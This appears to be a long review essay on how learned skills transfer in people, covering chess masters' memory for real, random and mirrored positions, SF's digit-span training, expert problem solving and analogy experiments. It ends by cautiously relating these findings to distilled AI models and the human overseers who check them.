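Karbach and Kray (2009) trained children, young adults and older adults with pictures of one or two cars or planes. People said whether the picture showed cars or planes for two pictures, then whether it showed one or two for the next two, and kept alternating with no signal telling them when to switch. After four days they were also better at remembering a series of numbers and at the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. A control group that practised the same judgements without switching did not improve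 on these two tests.

Taatgen suggests that people learned to prepare during the training. Without a signal, they had to keep track of where they were and get ready for the next picture before it appeared. The elements that do this compare what is on the screen with a mental note about the current stage. A person can use the same elements to get ready to look at the ink colour before the word appears in the Stroop task, or to rehearse the numbers at the right moments in the memory test. According to this explanation, people learned a strategy and did not increase their memory capacity. The training should therefore not help with a new task if the strategy is no use there or if people already use it.

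### What would count against Taatgen's theory

Taatgen acknowledged in 2013 that his theory had not yet made predictions. It had only reproduced known results, all from experiments in which transfer occurred. The best test would be to write models of two tasks, check each against people who do only that task, and then use the models to predict transfer between the tasks before anyone has measured it. If the predictions were repeatedly far off, that would count against the theory.

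He offers some predictions that researchers could test. If the picture's position on the screen showed people which question to answer, they could wait for it instead of preparing, so the training should produce much less transfer to the Stroop task, or none. Equal transfer with and without this signal would undermine his explanation. The theory also implies that the percentage of transfer between similar tasks should shrink as people practise the first one for longer, at least once they have learned its general steps. If the percentage stayed the same or rose, his account of how units become specific would be wrong.

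These tests would need strict rules, because the researcher who builds the models can adjust the result in several ways. Taatgen's software reorders the steps of a new task to increase the overlap with tasks already learned, on the assumption that people also try to reuse what they know. The researcher also decides which mental location holds each piece of information. The learning speed was set to 0.1 for the text editors, 0.2 for Elio's arithmetic, and 0.02 and 0.03 for the two experiments on far transfer. Taatgen plausibly attributes this variation to differences in what people already knew, but researchers would have to fix the learning speed in advance, because a close fit is less impressive when the speed can vary tenfold.

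Some results fit the shared-rules theory poorly. In the simulation of Karbach and Kray's control group, practice without switching made memory for numbers worse, but the real control group showed no such decline. Singley and Anderson also tested a version of Emacs with changed key commands, which they called "perverse Emacs", and found that old habits got in the way. A count of shared rules can't be negative, so it can't predict this negative transfer. Taatgen explains it as competition between old and new instructions, which adds a mechanism to the theory beyond the overlap between tasks.

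Either theory would also be hard to apply to a distilled model. Singley and Anderson could list the rules of text editing because they had a good account of how people edit text. Developers know the amplified overseer's steps, but the distilled model may not follow them, so counting the steps that two questions share would not reliably predict how much training on one helps with the other.

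## What happens to chess masters' recall when the pieces are shuffled?

Strong chess players can look at a position from a real game for five seconds and put most of the pieces back from memory. When researchers shuffle the pieces, the players lose most of this ability. Later studies show that they still do slightly better than beginners, although many textbooks say they do no better. In positions between these two extremes, recall falls gradually as fewer familiar groups of pieces remain on their usual squares.

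Singley and Anderson had to list the rules of text editing before they could say how similar two editors were. Chess researchers can instead alter a real position by varying amounts and measure how recall changes as boards become less like those the player has studied.

### The five-second task

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but were much better at picking out the right ones. He found a clearer difference in memory. After looking at a position with 25 pieces for five seconds, masters and grandmasters put about 23 or 24 of them back on the right squares, while weaker players did much worse.

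Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the task with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board with no time limit. The real positions came from about the 21st move of published games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4.

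Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces from real positions randomly over the board. All three players then recalled less than the beginner had from real positions, and playing strength made no difference. So the master did not have an unusually good memory in general.

The master's recall also varied from one set of real positions to another. On one set he got only 62 per cent of the pieces right, against more than 90 per cent for de Groot's masters. Some of those positions came from games between weaker players, and some were taken from the middle of an exchange. The master complained that certain positions looked "unreasonable". When Chase and Simon gave the three players nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, none of them in the middle of an exchange, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, the Class A player's from 34 to 49 and the beginner's from 18 to 33.

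### Chunks and templates

People can hold only a handful of separate items in mind for a few seconds. Chase and Simon argued that masters have the same limit as everyone else, but that each item they hold is a chunk of several pieces. A master remembers a castled king and the three pawns in front of it as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember four pieces. Five chunks of four or five pieces would account for 20 pieces or more.

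To find where chunks began, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as players put them on the board, and counted any gap of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Pieces placed in quick succession usually defended one another, stood on neighbouring squares, or shared a colour or type. Pieces on either side of a long gap had few such links beyond those expected by chance. In a second task, players copied a board that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance had much the same links as those they recalled in quick succession. Of the 77 chunks identified for the master, 60 were ordinary pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

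Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall the same number of chunks, with the master's chunks being larger. The master's first chunks were larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, but contrary to their prediction he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.3. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five boards in a row for five seconds each, and strong players again recalled more than the original theory allowed.

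Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. A master who recognizes the type of position an opening leads to already knows where the core pieces stand and only has to note details such as the bishop's square. In the computer version of the theory, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, but forming a new chunk takes longer than the five seconds available, so a player has to rely on patterns learned before the task.

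Learning a template may take hours, so the theory implies that masters have thousands and ordinary club players very few. It also implies that masters' largest chunks are very large. In a computer version of the recall task, the largest chunk per position averaged 10.1 pieces for masters and 6.1 for Class A players. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* supports this while identifying chunks differently, through repeated recall of positions. Among rated players, stronger players had larger maximum chunks.

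### The advantage that remains on random boards

The textbook version of Chase and Simon's result is that experts lose their advantage on random material. There was very little evidence for this at first, since their study had only one master, who saw two random middle-game boards in the memory task.

Gobet and Simon's *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996) covers 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, in which the master got about 2 pieces right and the beginner about 3.

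Stronger players recall random positions only slightly better than weaker players. Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, where class A players have ratings of 1800 to 2000, experts 2000 to 2200, and masters 2200 to 2400. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a gap of that size, the stronger player recalls about five more pieces from real positions and about one more from random ones. Most of the 13 experiments had fewer than 15 people, and only two found a statistically significant difference on random boards on their own, so researchers who ran one such experiment could easily conclude that there was no difference.

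Gobet and Simon checked whether stronger players simply guess more. In their data, masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares than experts or Class A players did, though the differences could have been due to chance.

The psychologists Vicente and Wang objected that researchers usually make a random board by shuffling the pieces of a master game, which keeps that game's mix of pieces. A master who knows which pieces tend to remain after 20 moves could use this knowledge. Vicente and Wang predicted that masters' advantage on random boards would disappear if researchers also chose the pieces at random.

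Gobet and Waters tested the prediction in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. Their fully random boards could have three black knights or lack a king. The table shows the average percentage of pieces each group recalled.

| Players | Real games | Shuffled pieces | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
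| Masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Class A and B | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Class C and D | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Stronger players still did slightly better on fully random boards. After adjusting for age and scores on a general test of visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would recall about 1.25 more pieces than an average club player. The effect was weak. Skill explained only about a tenth of the differences between people, and grandmasters did a little worse than the group below them.

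The same pattern appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, gathered experiments that used scrambled material from bridge, music, computer programming, sports and other fields. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments. Across the 28 groups with enough data, 903 people in all, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Expertise therefore accounts for about 17 per cent (0.41²) of the variation in recall.

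This figure is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish small studies that find weak effects. When Sala and Gobet corrected for the apparently missing studies, the correlation fell to 0.29, or about 8 per cent of the variance. Among the fields, music had the highest correlation, at 0.69, probably because the material was not very random. In most music experiments people recalled a few notes, each in one of only nine places on the stave, so a random sequence could easily resemble a real one. The correlations for sport and for a mixed group of other fields were 0.30 and 0.24, but with only three samples each, neither was significantly different from zero.

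### Boards between a real game and a random one

Random boards differ from real ones in almost every way, so we can't tell from recall of random boards which differences matter. Pertti Saariluoma, as well as Gobet and Simon, altered boards more selectively. The table lists the changes roughly in order of distance from real games. The results come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

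| Board | What changes | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid: each quarter comes from a different real game | The overall plan, but no piece leaves a square it could normally occupy | About as good as on real games |
| Mirrored top to bottom | Each side takes over the other's formation | Not reliably worse than on real games |
| Mirrored left to right | Kings and their pawns move to the unusual side | About a fifth fewer pieces than on real games |
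| Two quarters swapped | Half the board stands in the wrong place | Unmoved quarters good, moved quarters worse than random boards |
| All four quarters swapped | Every group stands in the wrong place | Close to random boards |
| Random | Everything except the mix of pieces | About 14 per cent of pieces for masters |

Saariluoma first tried swapping quarters of the board, which put Black's pieces where White's normally stand. The moved pieces stood out, and players may have chosen to ignore that part of the board. He then made the hybrid boards, which avoid this problem. Players recalled them about as well as real positions, although the four quarters were unrelated and some of the boards could not arise in a legal game. People can therefore remember a position that doesn't make sense as a whole, provided that its parts are familiar and in the right places.

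*Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) did the reverse, keeping every relation between the pieces while changing where they stood. Chess notation labels the columns a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. A common defensive formation is a White king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Mirroring the board from top to bottom turns this into a Black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, which is just as common. Mirroring it from left to right puts the White king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2, which is much rarer. Either way, the pieces attack and defend one another exactly as before, and, apart from the few positions where a player can still castle, the side that was winning is still winning.

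Twenty-five players saw real positions and positions mirrored left to right, top to bottom, or both ways, for five seconds each. None of them seemed to notice the mirroring. Real positions and top-to-bottom mirrors gave similar results, as did left-to-right and double mirrors, so the table combines each pair.

| Players | Real and top-to-bottom (%) | Left-to-right and double (%) | Share of recall lost |
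|---|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 77.3 | 62.9 | 19% |
| 11 experts | 49.7 | 38.6 | 22% |
| 9 Class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 | 20% |

Masters lost the most, 14.4 percentage points against 7 for Class A players, but each group's recall fell by about a fifth. Masters looking at the rarer mirror-image positions still did much better than experts looking at real positions. On a few random boards, masters recalled 3.6 pieces correctly, experts 3.4 and Class A players 3.1. This is the usual order, but with 25 players, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

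Players recalled fewer pieces on altered boards mainly because they left more out. Masters omitted 2 pieces on real positions and 6 on left-to-right mirrors, but misplaced only slightly more, 4.7 instead of 3.9. Experts misplaced more pieces than any other group, 7 to 8 on every kind of board. Gobet and Simon suggest that experts have enough templates to recognize a type of position but too few slots to correct the details, so they put some pieces where that type of position normally has them.

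### A program that learns only patterns

To test whether chunks alone could produce these losses, Gobet and Simon wrote a program that learned patterns from several thousand grandmaster positions. It stored the pieces near randomly chosen squares on each board, along with the squares those pieces stood on. It recognized patterns through a branching series of tests. The program contained no information about plans or good moves.

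They then tested it on 50 new positions, each in four versions. It recalled 65.4 per cent of the pieces on real positions, 63.2 on top-to-bottom mirrors, 53.3 on left-to-right mirrors and 52.5 on double mirrors. Its recall averaged 11.4 points higher on the first two versions than on the last two, compared with a difference of 10.3 points for the human players.

The program did worse on left-to-right mirrors because of the games it was trained on. In 10,500 recent games that Gobet and Simon counted, 82 per cent of White kings and 85 per cent of Black kings stood on the right-hand side of the board (as White sees it) after 20 moves, while only 10 and 6 per cent stood on the left. A program trained on such games stores many patterns around a king on the right and few around one on the left. Left-to-right mirrored positions are therefore out of distribution for the program only in the sense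 that they were rare in its training.

Close agreement between a program and people is good evidence only if a rival account would have predicted something else, and here one did. The psychologist Dennis Holding had suggested that chunks record how pieces relate to each other but not where they are, so one chunk could serve for a castled king on any side. In its extreme form, this account predicts that mirroring a position would not reduce recall.

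The later, more complete program that Gobet and Waters used fits players' recall less well on boards where a third of the pieces had random identities and squares. The program predicted that grandmasters would recall 53 per cent of these boards, but they recalled only 28 per cent, compared with 84 per cent of real positions. Some players said they had given up on the whole board and concentrated on one part of it. When Gobet and Waters made the program look at only two rows, its results came closer to the players'.

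Recall should also drop steeply if large chunks matter most. If a third of the pieces change at random, a group of two pieces has about a 44 per cent chance of staying intact (⅔ × ⅔), a group of five about 13 per cent, and a template core of ten less than 2 per cent. Changing a third of a board can therefore reduce a master's recall by much more than a third, even though she can still recognize parts of broken chunks. Mirroring the board reduces recall less because it moves whole groups together, and many groups are familiar on either side.

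This suggests that a question can be unfamiliar to a distilled model even when it is logically equivalent to one in the training set. If almost all the cities in the training questions have a river running east to west, a model that had stored patterns as specifically as the chess program might do worse on the same transit problem in a city whose river runs north to south. Its failure might also be less visible than the players' was. They had been told not to guess, and they mostly left squares empty when they didn't recognize a group of pieces, whereas a model that has learned to give a verdict on every question will give one even when the question is unfamiliar.

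### Patterns or understanding?

Chunks that include location explain why players lose only part of their recall on altered boards. Each kind of altered board contains some familiar groups on familiar squares, and the fewer it contains, the less players recall. These chunks also explain masters' small advantage on random boards. Simon estimated that masters know about 50,000 chunks, so they will notice more of the small groups that turn up by chance, just as someone who knows 50,000 English words will find more words in a grid of random letters than someone who knows 5,000.

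Other theories attribute masters' recall to high-level understanding, but their predictions about random, mirrored and hybrid boards are wrong, or at least need extra assumptions. These theories hold that a master remembers a position by a description, such as "an Italian opening in which White is pressing on the white squares", and works out where the pieces must be. A random board has no such description, so the master's advantage should vanish. A mirrored board can be described as well as the original, so recall should hardly fall. A hybrid board, put together from four unrelated games, should be hard to recall. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet compares four theories of chess players' memory and counts random and distorted boards among the evidence that best separates them.

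Defenders of high-level understanding can add assumptions to explain how masters remember scattered pieces. Masters know the board better than novices and can say more accurately whether a square such as e4 is black or white. This might help them remember where pieces stand, even without familiar groups, and Gobet and Simon accept that it may contribute. Stronger players might also take in individual pieces faster, which Gobet and Waters say they cannot rule out.

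Masters may also use general concepts, which the results don't rule out. Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes research by Lane and Chang, who argue that conceptual knowledge helps players remember positions whose patterns are unfamiliar. Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop stuck behind its own pawns. A player who understands this idea can use it to make sense of many positions that look quite different. Lane and Chang gave people a recall task and a test of chess knowledge, and those with more knowledge and experience remembered positions better. But people who know more about chess have usually seen more positions too, so it is hard to separate the effect of concepts from that of patterns. Masters probably use both, relying on specific patterns to respond quickly when they see a board for only five seconds.

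### How much the recall studies can show

Recall tasks ask players to put pieces back on a board, which is not part of chess. According to Gobet and Waters, players learn patterns because the patterns suggest moves, and their good recall is a side effect. A player could therefore remember a mirrored position poorly and still play it well. Many different patterns can prompt the same plan, such as an attack on the king, and Gobet and Simon point out that recall tasks cannot show how general these responses are. To find out, researchers have to ask players to choose moves in positions outside their usual openings, just as they have to test a chess-playing network on its moves in altered positions.

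Most of the evidence also comes from small groups, because there are few masters to test. The mirror results for masters come from five people, and Saariluoma tested swapped boards on players below master level. Gobet, who helped develop template theory, co-wrote the review of random boards, the mirror study, the test of fully random boards and the meta-analysis. Neither the small groups nor Gobet's involvement casts doubt on the drop in recall from real to random boards, which is large and has been found by many researchers. Stronger players' advantage of about one piece on random boards is less secure, and independent researchers could test it by showing a few hundred rated players the same set of boards.

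## How do experts fare on problems outside what they practised?

Experts do worse on problems outside what they have practised, but in neighbouring areas they still do much better than beginners. They can no longer recognize the answer at once, but they keep their general way of working through a problem. People also often fail to use knowledge they already have, and sometimes a hint that it applies is enough.

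### Chess players outside their own openings

In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), the psychologists Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested how well players solve chess problems and recall positions. They made use of the fact that strong players specialize in certain openings, which are standard sequences of first moves. Each opening leads to its own kinds of position, so players tend to study a few closely and know the others less well.

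Bilalić and his colleagues compared chess players of similar overall strength who specialized in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings and from openings they did not play. Positions familiar to some players were unfamiliar to others, so it is unlikely that the unfamiliar problems were simply harder.

On both tasks, players did better with positions from their own openings, performing about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, give one standard deviation as 200 Elo points and conclude that, outside her speciality, a grandmaster would play only at master level.

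A player rated 200 points above her opponent has about a 76 per cent chance of winning. If two equally strong players meet in an opening that only one of them knows, and the one who doesn't know it plays 200 points below her usual level, her chance of winning falls from one in two to about one in four. This conversion is rough because the experiment measured recall and problem solving, not whole games.

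A master rated 2300 who plays like someone rated 2100 would still be a strong player. The average rating is 1500, so she would have lost only a quarter of her lead over the average player.

The players also followed a few lines of play far ahead in their own openings, but in unfamiliar positions they considered more moves and looked less far ahead. Chunk theory would predict this, since a player who recognizes a type of position already has a good idea of which moves deserve attention.

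Bilalić and colleagues concluded that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with the problem area than on general strategies. They added that the search for general strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because no participant was taught a strategy.

### Memorized openings

Some of a specialist's knowledge is of no use outside the specialty. Chassy and Gobet distinguish single-use knowledge, such as the right ninth move in one chess opening, from knowledge with many uses, such as the principle of getting the king to safety early. To estimate how much single-use knowledge players have, they compared 76,562 games played in 2008 with a database of established opening moves. In each game, they identified the first player to depart from the established moves and assumed that she knew all the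 moves up to that point. Stronger players followed the established moves for longer. Chassy and Gobet estimated that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves.

The method could overestimate or underestimate how many established moves a player has memorized. A strong player can work out an established move without having memorized it, and a player who deliberately departs from the established moves may know many more of them.

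Chassy and Gobet also describe opening knowledge as "compiled search". Many people spent decades working out the best moves, and a player today can learn the results without repeating the work. Distillation does something similar for an AI model. Learning this way has a weakness, which some players exploit by preparing a new move at home, called a novelty, to take an opponent out of the positions she has studied. She then has to work out her reply at the board, while the player who prepared the move may have analysed what comes next.

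### When a familiar answer gets in the way

Recognition can also mislead an expert. In the *Inflexibility of experts* experiments, chess players tried to solve problems that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations (600 Elo points) weaker.

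This loss is three times as large as the loss from playing outside one's own openings, although the two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. A misleading pattern probably does more harm than a missing one because a player who has found a plausible answer may stop looking, while a player who recognizes nothing knows that she has to search. The stronger players were less prone to the effect.

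### A memory for digits but not for letters

A chess player can still use many of the patterns she has learned in chess positions outside her speciality. A runner called SF acquired a skill whose transfer had a sharper limit. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon first described his case in 1980, and Chase and Ericsson gave a later account in *Skill and Working Memory* (1982).

An experimenter read digits at one per second to SF, who repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He began with a normal span of 7 digits. By the fourth day he had reached 8 or 9 and thought he could go no further, but on the fifth day he passed 10. Over two years and 264 sessions he worked up to a best score of 82.

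SF, a very good long-distance runner, had started to hear the digits as running times. He heard 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was close to the world record for the mile. Later he used years and people's ages for groups of digits that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. He also learned to store these groups in a fixed order, with groups inside larger groups, so that he could recall them.

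The researchers tested whether SF relied on these codes by giving him lists that contained no possible running times. At that stage he had no other codes and averaged 16 digits. His score dropped by about 20 per cent, to roughly 13. On lists made up entirely of possible running times, it rose by more than 25 per cent, to at least 20.

SF's span for consonants did not increase. Neither did DD's, a second runner who learned SF's system and reached 68 digits. Chase and Ericsson concluded from these and other tests that practice had not enlarged the runners' short-term memory, which could still reliably hold only three or four items. Instead, the runners had developed a way of turning digits into things they already knew.

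SF's filing system does not depend on digits, so in principle it could have worked for letters. But SF had no quick way to turn a string of consonants into something memorable, and so had nothing to file. The tests with letters also measured only first attempts. Someone who has worked out one code may well work out another faster than a beginner would, and a test that compared learning times might have shown this.

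### Psychologists designing an experiment in another field

Experts can use more of what they know when a problem comes from a neighbouring field. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, asked 19 people to think aloud while designing a study for a cola manufacturer. The manufacturer had received complaints about the taste and wanted to find out what people taste when they drink his cola, compared with two other brands.

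Both the design experts and the domain experts had at least ten years' experience of designing experiments, but only the domain experts' experience was with experiments on the senses. The table's last column shows how often people moved to a different stage of the work from one statement to the next.

| Group | People | Average time (minutes) | Average number of designs | Moves to a different stage |
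|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (undergraduates) | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Intermediates (graduate students) | 3 | 9 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Design experts | 3 | 13 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Domain experts | 4 | 14 | 4.2 | 20% |

Both groups of experts worked in much the same order. They made sure they understood the question, chose a type of experiment, filled in its details and checked for anything that might distort the results. Beginners moved between these stages in an order that was hard to tell from chance.

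The design experts moved back and forth between stages more than twice as often as the domain experts. Schraagen had predicted this, because people who lack knowledge of the subject get stuck more often. One design expert got past gaps in his knowledge by imagining that he had already run the study and asking what he could do with the data. If he did not know, he took it as a sign that perhaps he should not run the study.

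Schraagen's later article, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), reports that their designs were still considerably worse than those of people who knew this type of problem. According to Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, other specialists rated the designs, and the outsiders' were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. An outsider might, for example, ask each person to taste twenty colas in a row without knowing how soon people stop noticing differences. Schraagen's summary is that the form of the experts' reasoning stayed intact while its content suffered.

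The study had three design experts, so it can show only large differences. Schraagen also classified the statements himself, and no one else checked his classifications. The evidence that the outsiders kept an orderly method is therefore weaker than it looks, but the finding agrees with other studies.

### How far a general method reaches

Schunn and Anderson describe a study in which Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people how they would raise crop production if they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture. The study compared specialists on the Soviet Union, political scientists who studied other regions, chemists, and students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

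The Soviet specialists and the other political scientists both spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few general solutions. The chemists and students spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. Political scientists therefore used the same approach outside their own region, but the chemists, though also trained scientists, did no better than the students. Schunn and Anderson note that the chemists may have had the right skills but not enough knowledge of politics to use them.

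Schunn and Anderson asked four psychologists who specialized in memory, six who did not, and 30 undergraduates to investigate a question from memory research: why people remember material better when they space out their practice. Participants read about two possible explanations, then used a computer program to design experiments, predict the results and see simulated results. The two groups of psychologists had similar careers, except that the specialists averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5.

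The researchers wrote each skill as a production rule and classified it by whether using it required facts about memory. For example, "If an effect is very small, ignore it" applies in any science, but a rule for choosing how long to wait before a memory test requires knowing which delays are useful. The researchers expected both groups of psychologists to have the general skills, and only the specialists to have those that depend on facts about memory.

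Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists use many general skills when they design and interpret experiments, and that bright, motivated undergraduates lack many of them. The study compared people with different careers, so it can't show that research experience produced the skills. People who already think this way may be more likely to become researchers. They partly allowed for this by comparing undergraduates with higher and lower mathematics scores.

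Some evidence suggests that people can be taught general methods. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes a mathematics course in which Alan Schoenfeld taught students to monitor their own work. Before the course, 60 per cent jumped into one approach and pursued it regardless, compared with 20 per cent afterwards. This counts against the pessimism of Bilalić and his colleagues, at least within mathematics. However, Schoenfeld also found that general advice on problem solving helped students only once they knew the relevant mathematics.

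### Teaching the principle

If experts keep general methods and lose particular answers, teaching people general principles ought to help them with new problems. Judd tested this in 1908 with schoolboys who threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims where the target appears to be will miss. Judd explained this to half the boys before they began.

At first the explanation made no significant difference. Then Judd changed the depth of the water, and the boys who had heard the explanation did considerably better than the others. A likely reason is that the right distance to aim from the apparent target depends on the depth. A boy can learn the distance for one depth by trial and error, but if he knows why he has to adjust his aim, he can work out how to change it for another depth.

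Judd's experiment also shows why a test on the practised task can mislead. The two groups performed alike at the first depth, although they had learned different things.

### The radiation problem

People who know an idea that would solve a problem may not think to use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this with a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation. Rays strong enough to destroy it will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants found it, and they needed a hint.

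Before giving people this problem, Gick and Holyoak had them read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Several roads lead to it, all with mines that a large group of soldiers would set off. The general sends a small group down each road, and the groups arrive together. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* gives these success rates from the experiments published in 1980.

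| What people had before the tumour problem | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 10% |
| The general's story and two irrelevant ones, no hint | 20% |
| The same three stories, and a hint that one might help | 92% |

Everyone in the last two rows had memorized the stories, but most of those without a hint did not connect the general's solution with the tumour. The hint did not specify which story to use or how to adapt it.

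In 1974, Stephen Reed and colleagues found that people who had solved one puzzle were no faster or more accurate on a second with the same underlying structure. Transfer increased greatly when the researchers added a paragraph explaining how the two puzzles were related.

People's beliefs about a task can have the same effect as a hint. In an experiment described by Chase and Ericsson, Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and black and white stones, then showed them a position to remember. When people thought the position came from go, they recalled almost twice as many stones that mattered in go as stones that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it came from gomoku, the reverse happened. The go and gomoku positions were the same, except that the experimenters had rotated the board and swapped the colours.

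Experts need hints less often than novices, at least in their own subject. Schraagen cites Laura Novick (1988), who found that experts, unlike novices, spontaneously used an earlier problem to solve a new one that looked different but had the same structure. Experts also seem to notice different things about a problem than novices do. In another study, physicists sorted physics problems by the laws needed to solve them, while undergraduates tended to sort them by the objects involved, such as blocks on a slope.

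### Practice on varied examples

People can also learn to notice the structure if they see it in more than one setting. In later experiments published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories from different subjects that both involved dividing a force and bringing it together. Without any hint, they solved the tumour problem more than twice as often as people who had read only one story.

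Gick and Holyoak also asked people to write down what two stories had in common, and rated how well each answer captured the shared idea, which psychologists call a schema. Without a hint, 91 per cent of people who described it well solved the tumour problem, compared with 40 per cent of those who described it partly and 30 per cent of those who described it poorly. Some of this difference may be due to general ability, because people who are good at finding what two stories share may also be good at puzzles. The comparison between one story and two does not have this problem, because the experimenters chose how many stories each person read.

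In Gick and Holyoak's study, nearly 80 per cent of people who had read stories illustrating the principle found the solution, compared with 66 per cent of those given only the principle. Comparing examples also helped business students in a study by Dedre Gentner and colleagues. Students who compared cases that used the same negotiation principle were more than twice as likely to use it in a later negotiation as those who described each case separately.

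*Transfer Learning in Humans*, an online literature review, quotes research on professional training that recommends varying practice, mixing types of task and analysing errors. It also reports a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese (2008) of studies in which 2,183 people learned to program or use software. Some trainers encouraged learners to explore and make mistakes, while others taught them to avoid mistakes.

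People who had made mistakes while learning did better afterwards by 0.44 standard deviations overall, so the average person in this group did better than about 67 per cent of the other group. On tasks that required changing a learned procedure, the difference was 0.8 standard deviations, or better than about 79 per cent. The method worked only when learners could tell clearly that they had made a mistake. It probably helps because learners who explore see more situations and practise recovering from trouble, as people have to do when a task changes.

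### Two routes to transfer

David Perkins and Gavriel Salomon explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of transfer. Low-road transfer happens automatically when a new situation looks or feels like one a person has practised in. A car driver can manage a van or a truck this way because the wheel and windscreen prompt familiar actions. High-road transfer requires a person to work out deliberately what two situations have in common and apply a principle from one to the other. She can do this in advance, by asking where else an idea might be useful, or later, by searching her memory for something that might help with a new problem.

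The radiation problem is hard because a hospital doesn't look like a fortress, so the problem doesn't automatically remind people of the fortress story they have read. A hint to use the story helps because it makes them search their memories. SF's codes for memorizing digits didn't fit consonants, so neither automatic recall nor deliberate search could help him with consonants unless he stopped to invent new codes.

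Even a well-practised skill can fail to appear when its usual triggers are missing. Carraher and colleagues (1985) studied young people in Brazil who did rapid mental arithmetic in their work on the street. They solved 98 per cent of problems correctly on the street but only 36 per cent in a laboratory, where they also used different methods. The difference probably has several causes, including the unfamiliarity of being tested, but they clearly knew more arithmetic than they showed in the laboratory.

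A response can be automatic without being superficial, although Perkins and Salomon's labels can make the low road sound inferior. Automatic processes are fast and make few demands on short-term memory. Daniel Kahneman argues that skilled expertise consists largely of fast, automatic responses, and that when these are wrong, the fault often lies in slow deliberation's failure to correct them. The way physicists sorted problems by the physical laws involved also suggests that people can learn through experience to see structure quickly.

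### What this would imply for distilled models

Distillation might supply something like low-road transfer, in which a model answers quickly when a question resembles its training questions. The amplified overseer might supply something like high-road transfer, because the overseer can stop to consider what kind of question it is, divide it up and look for a principle that applies. This is an inference from studies of people, none of which tested an AI model.

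Human learners move from slow reasoning to pattern recognition as they practise. In a 1958 study that Chase and Ericsson describe, Rayner followed people learning gomoku over five weeks. At first they worked out sequences of moves, and gradually they switched to looking for patterns for which they knew a winning reply. A distilled model used on its own has no slow method to return to.

If the comparison holds, the overseer should handle a strange question somewhat as Schraagen's design experts handled the cola problem. In the port-city example, breaking down the question still lets the human ask about cost, usefulness and risk in a sensible order, but the cost estimate she gets back leaves out the harbour tunnel. Her verdict may then be like the experts' plans, which were well organized but unlikely to work in practice.

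Her subquestions may also work as hints. Suppose the model has learned from questions about river cities that tunnels are expensive, but does not apply this to harbours. If she asks, "Does anything you know about building under rivers matter here?", it may give a much better estimate. The limit is that she has to suspect something is missing before she can ask. Unlike Gick and Holyoak, who knew which story was relevant, an overseer often won't know which knowledge the model needs.

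Someone also has to decide when a question needs the slow method. The chess players searched more widely in unfamiliar positions, but a familiar solution kept even experts from looking for a better one. Users of a distilled model aren't warned when a question is unfamiliar to the model unless developers build a way to detect this, for instance by sending a sample of questions to the overseer and comparing its answers with the model's.

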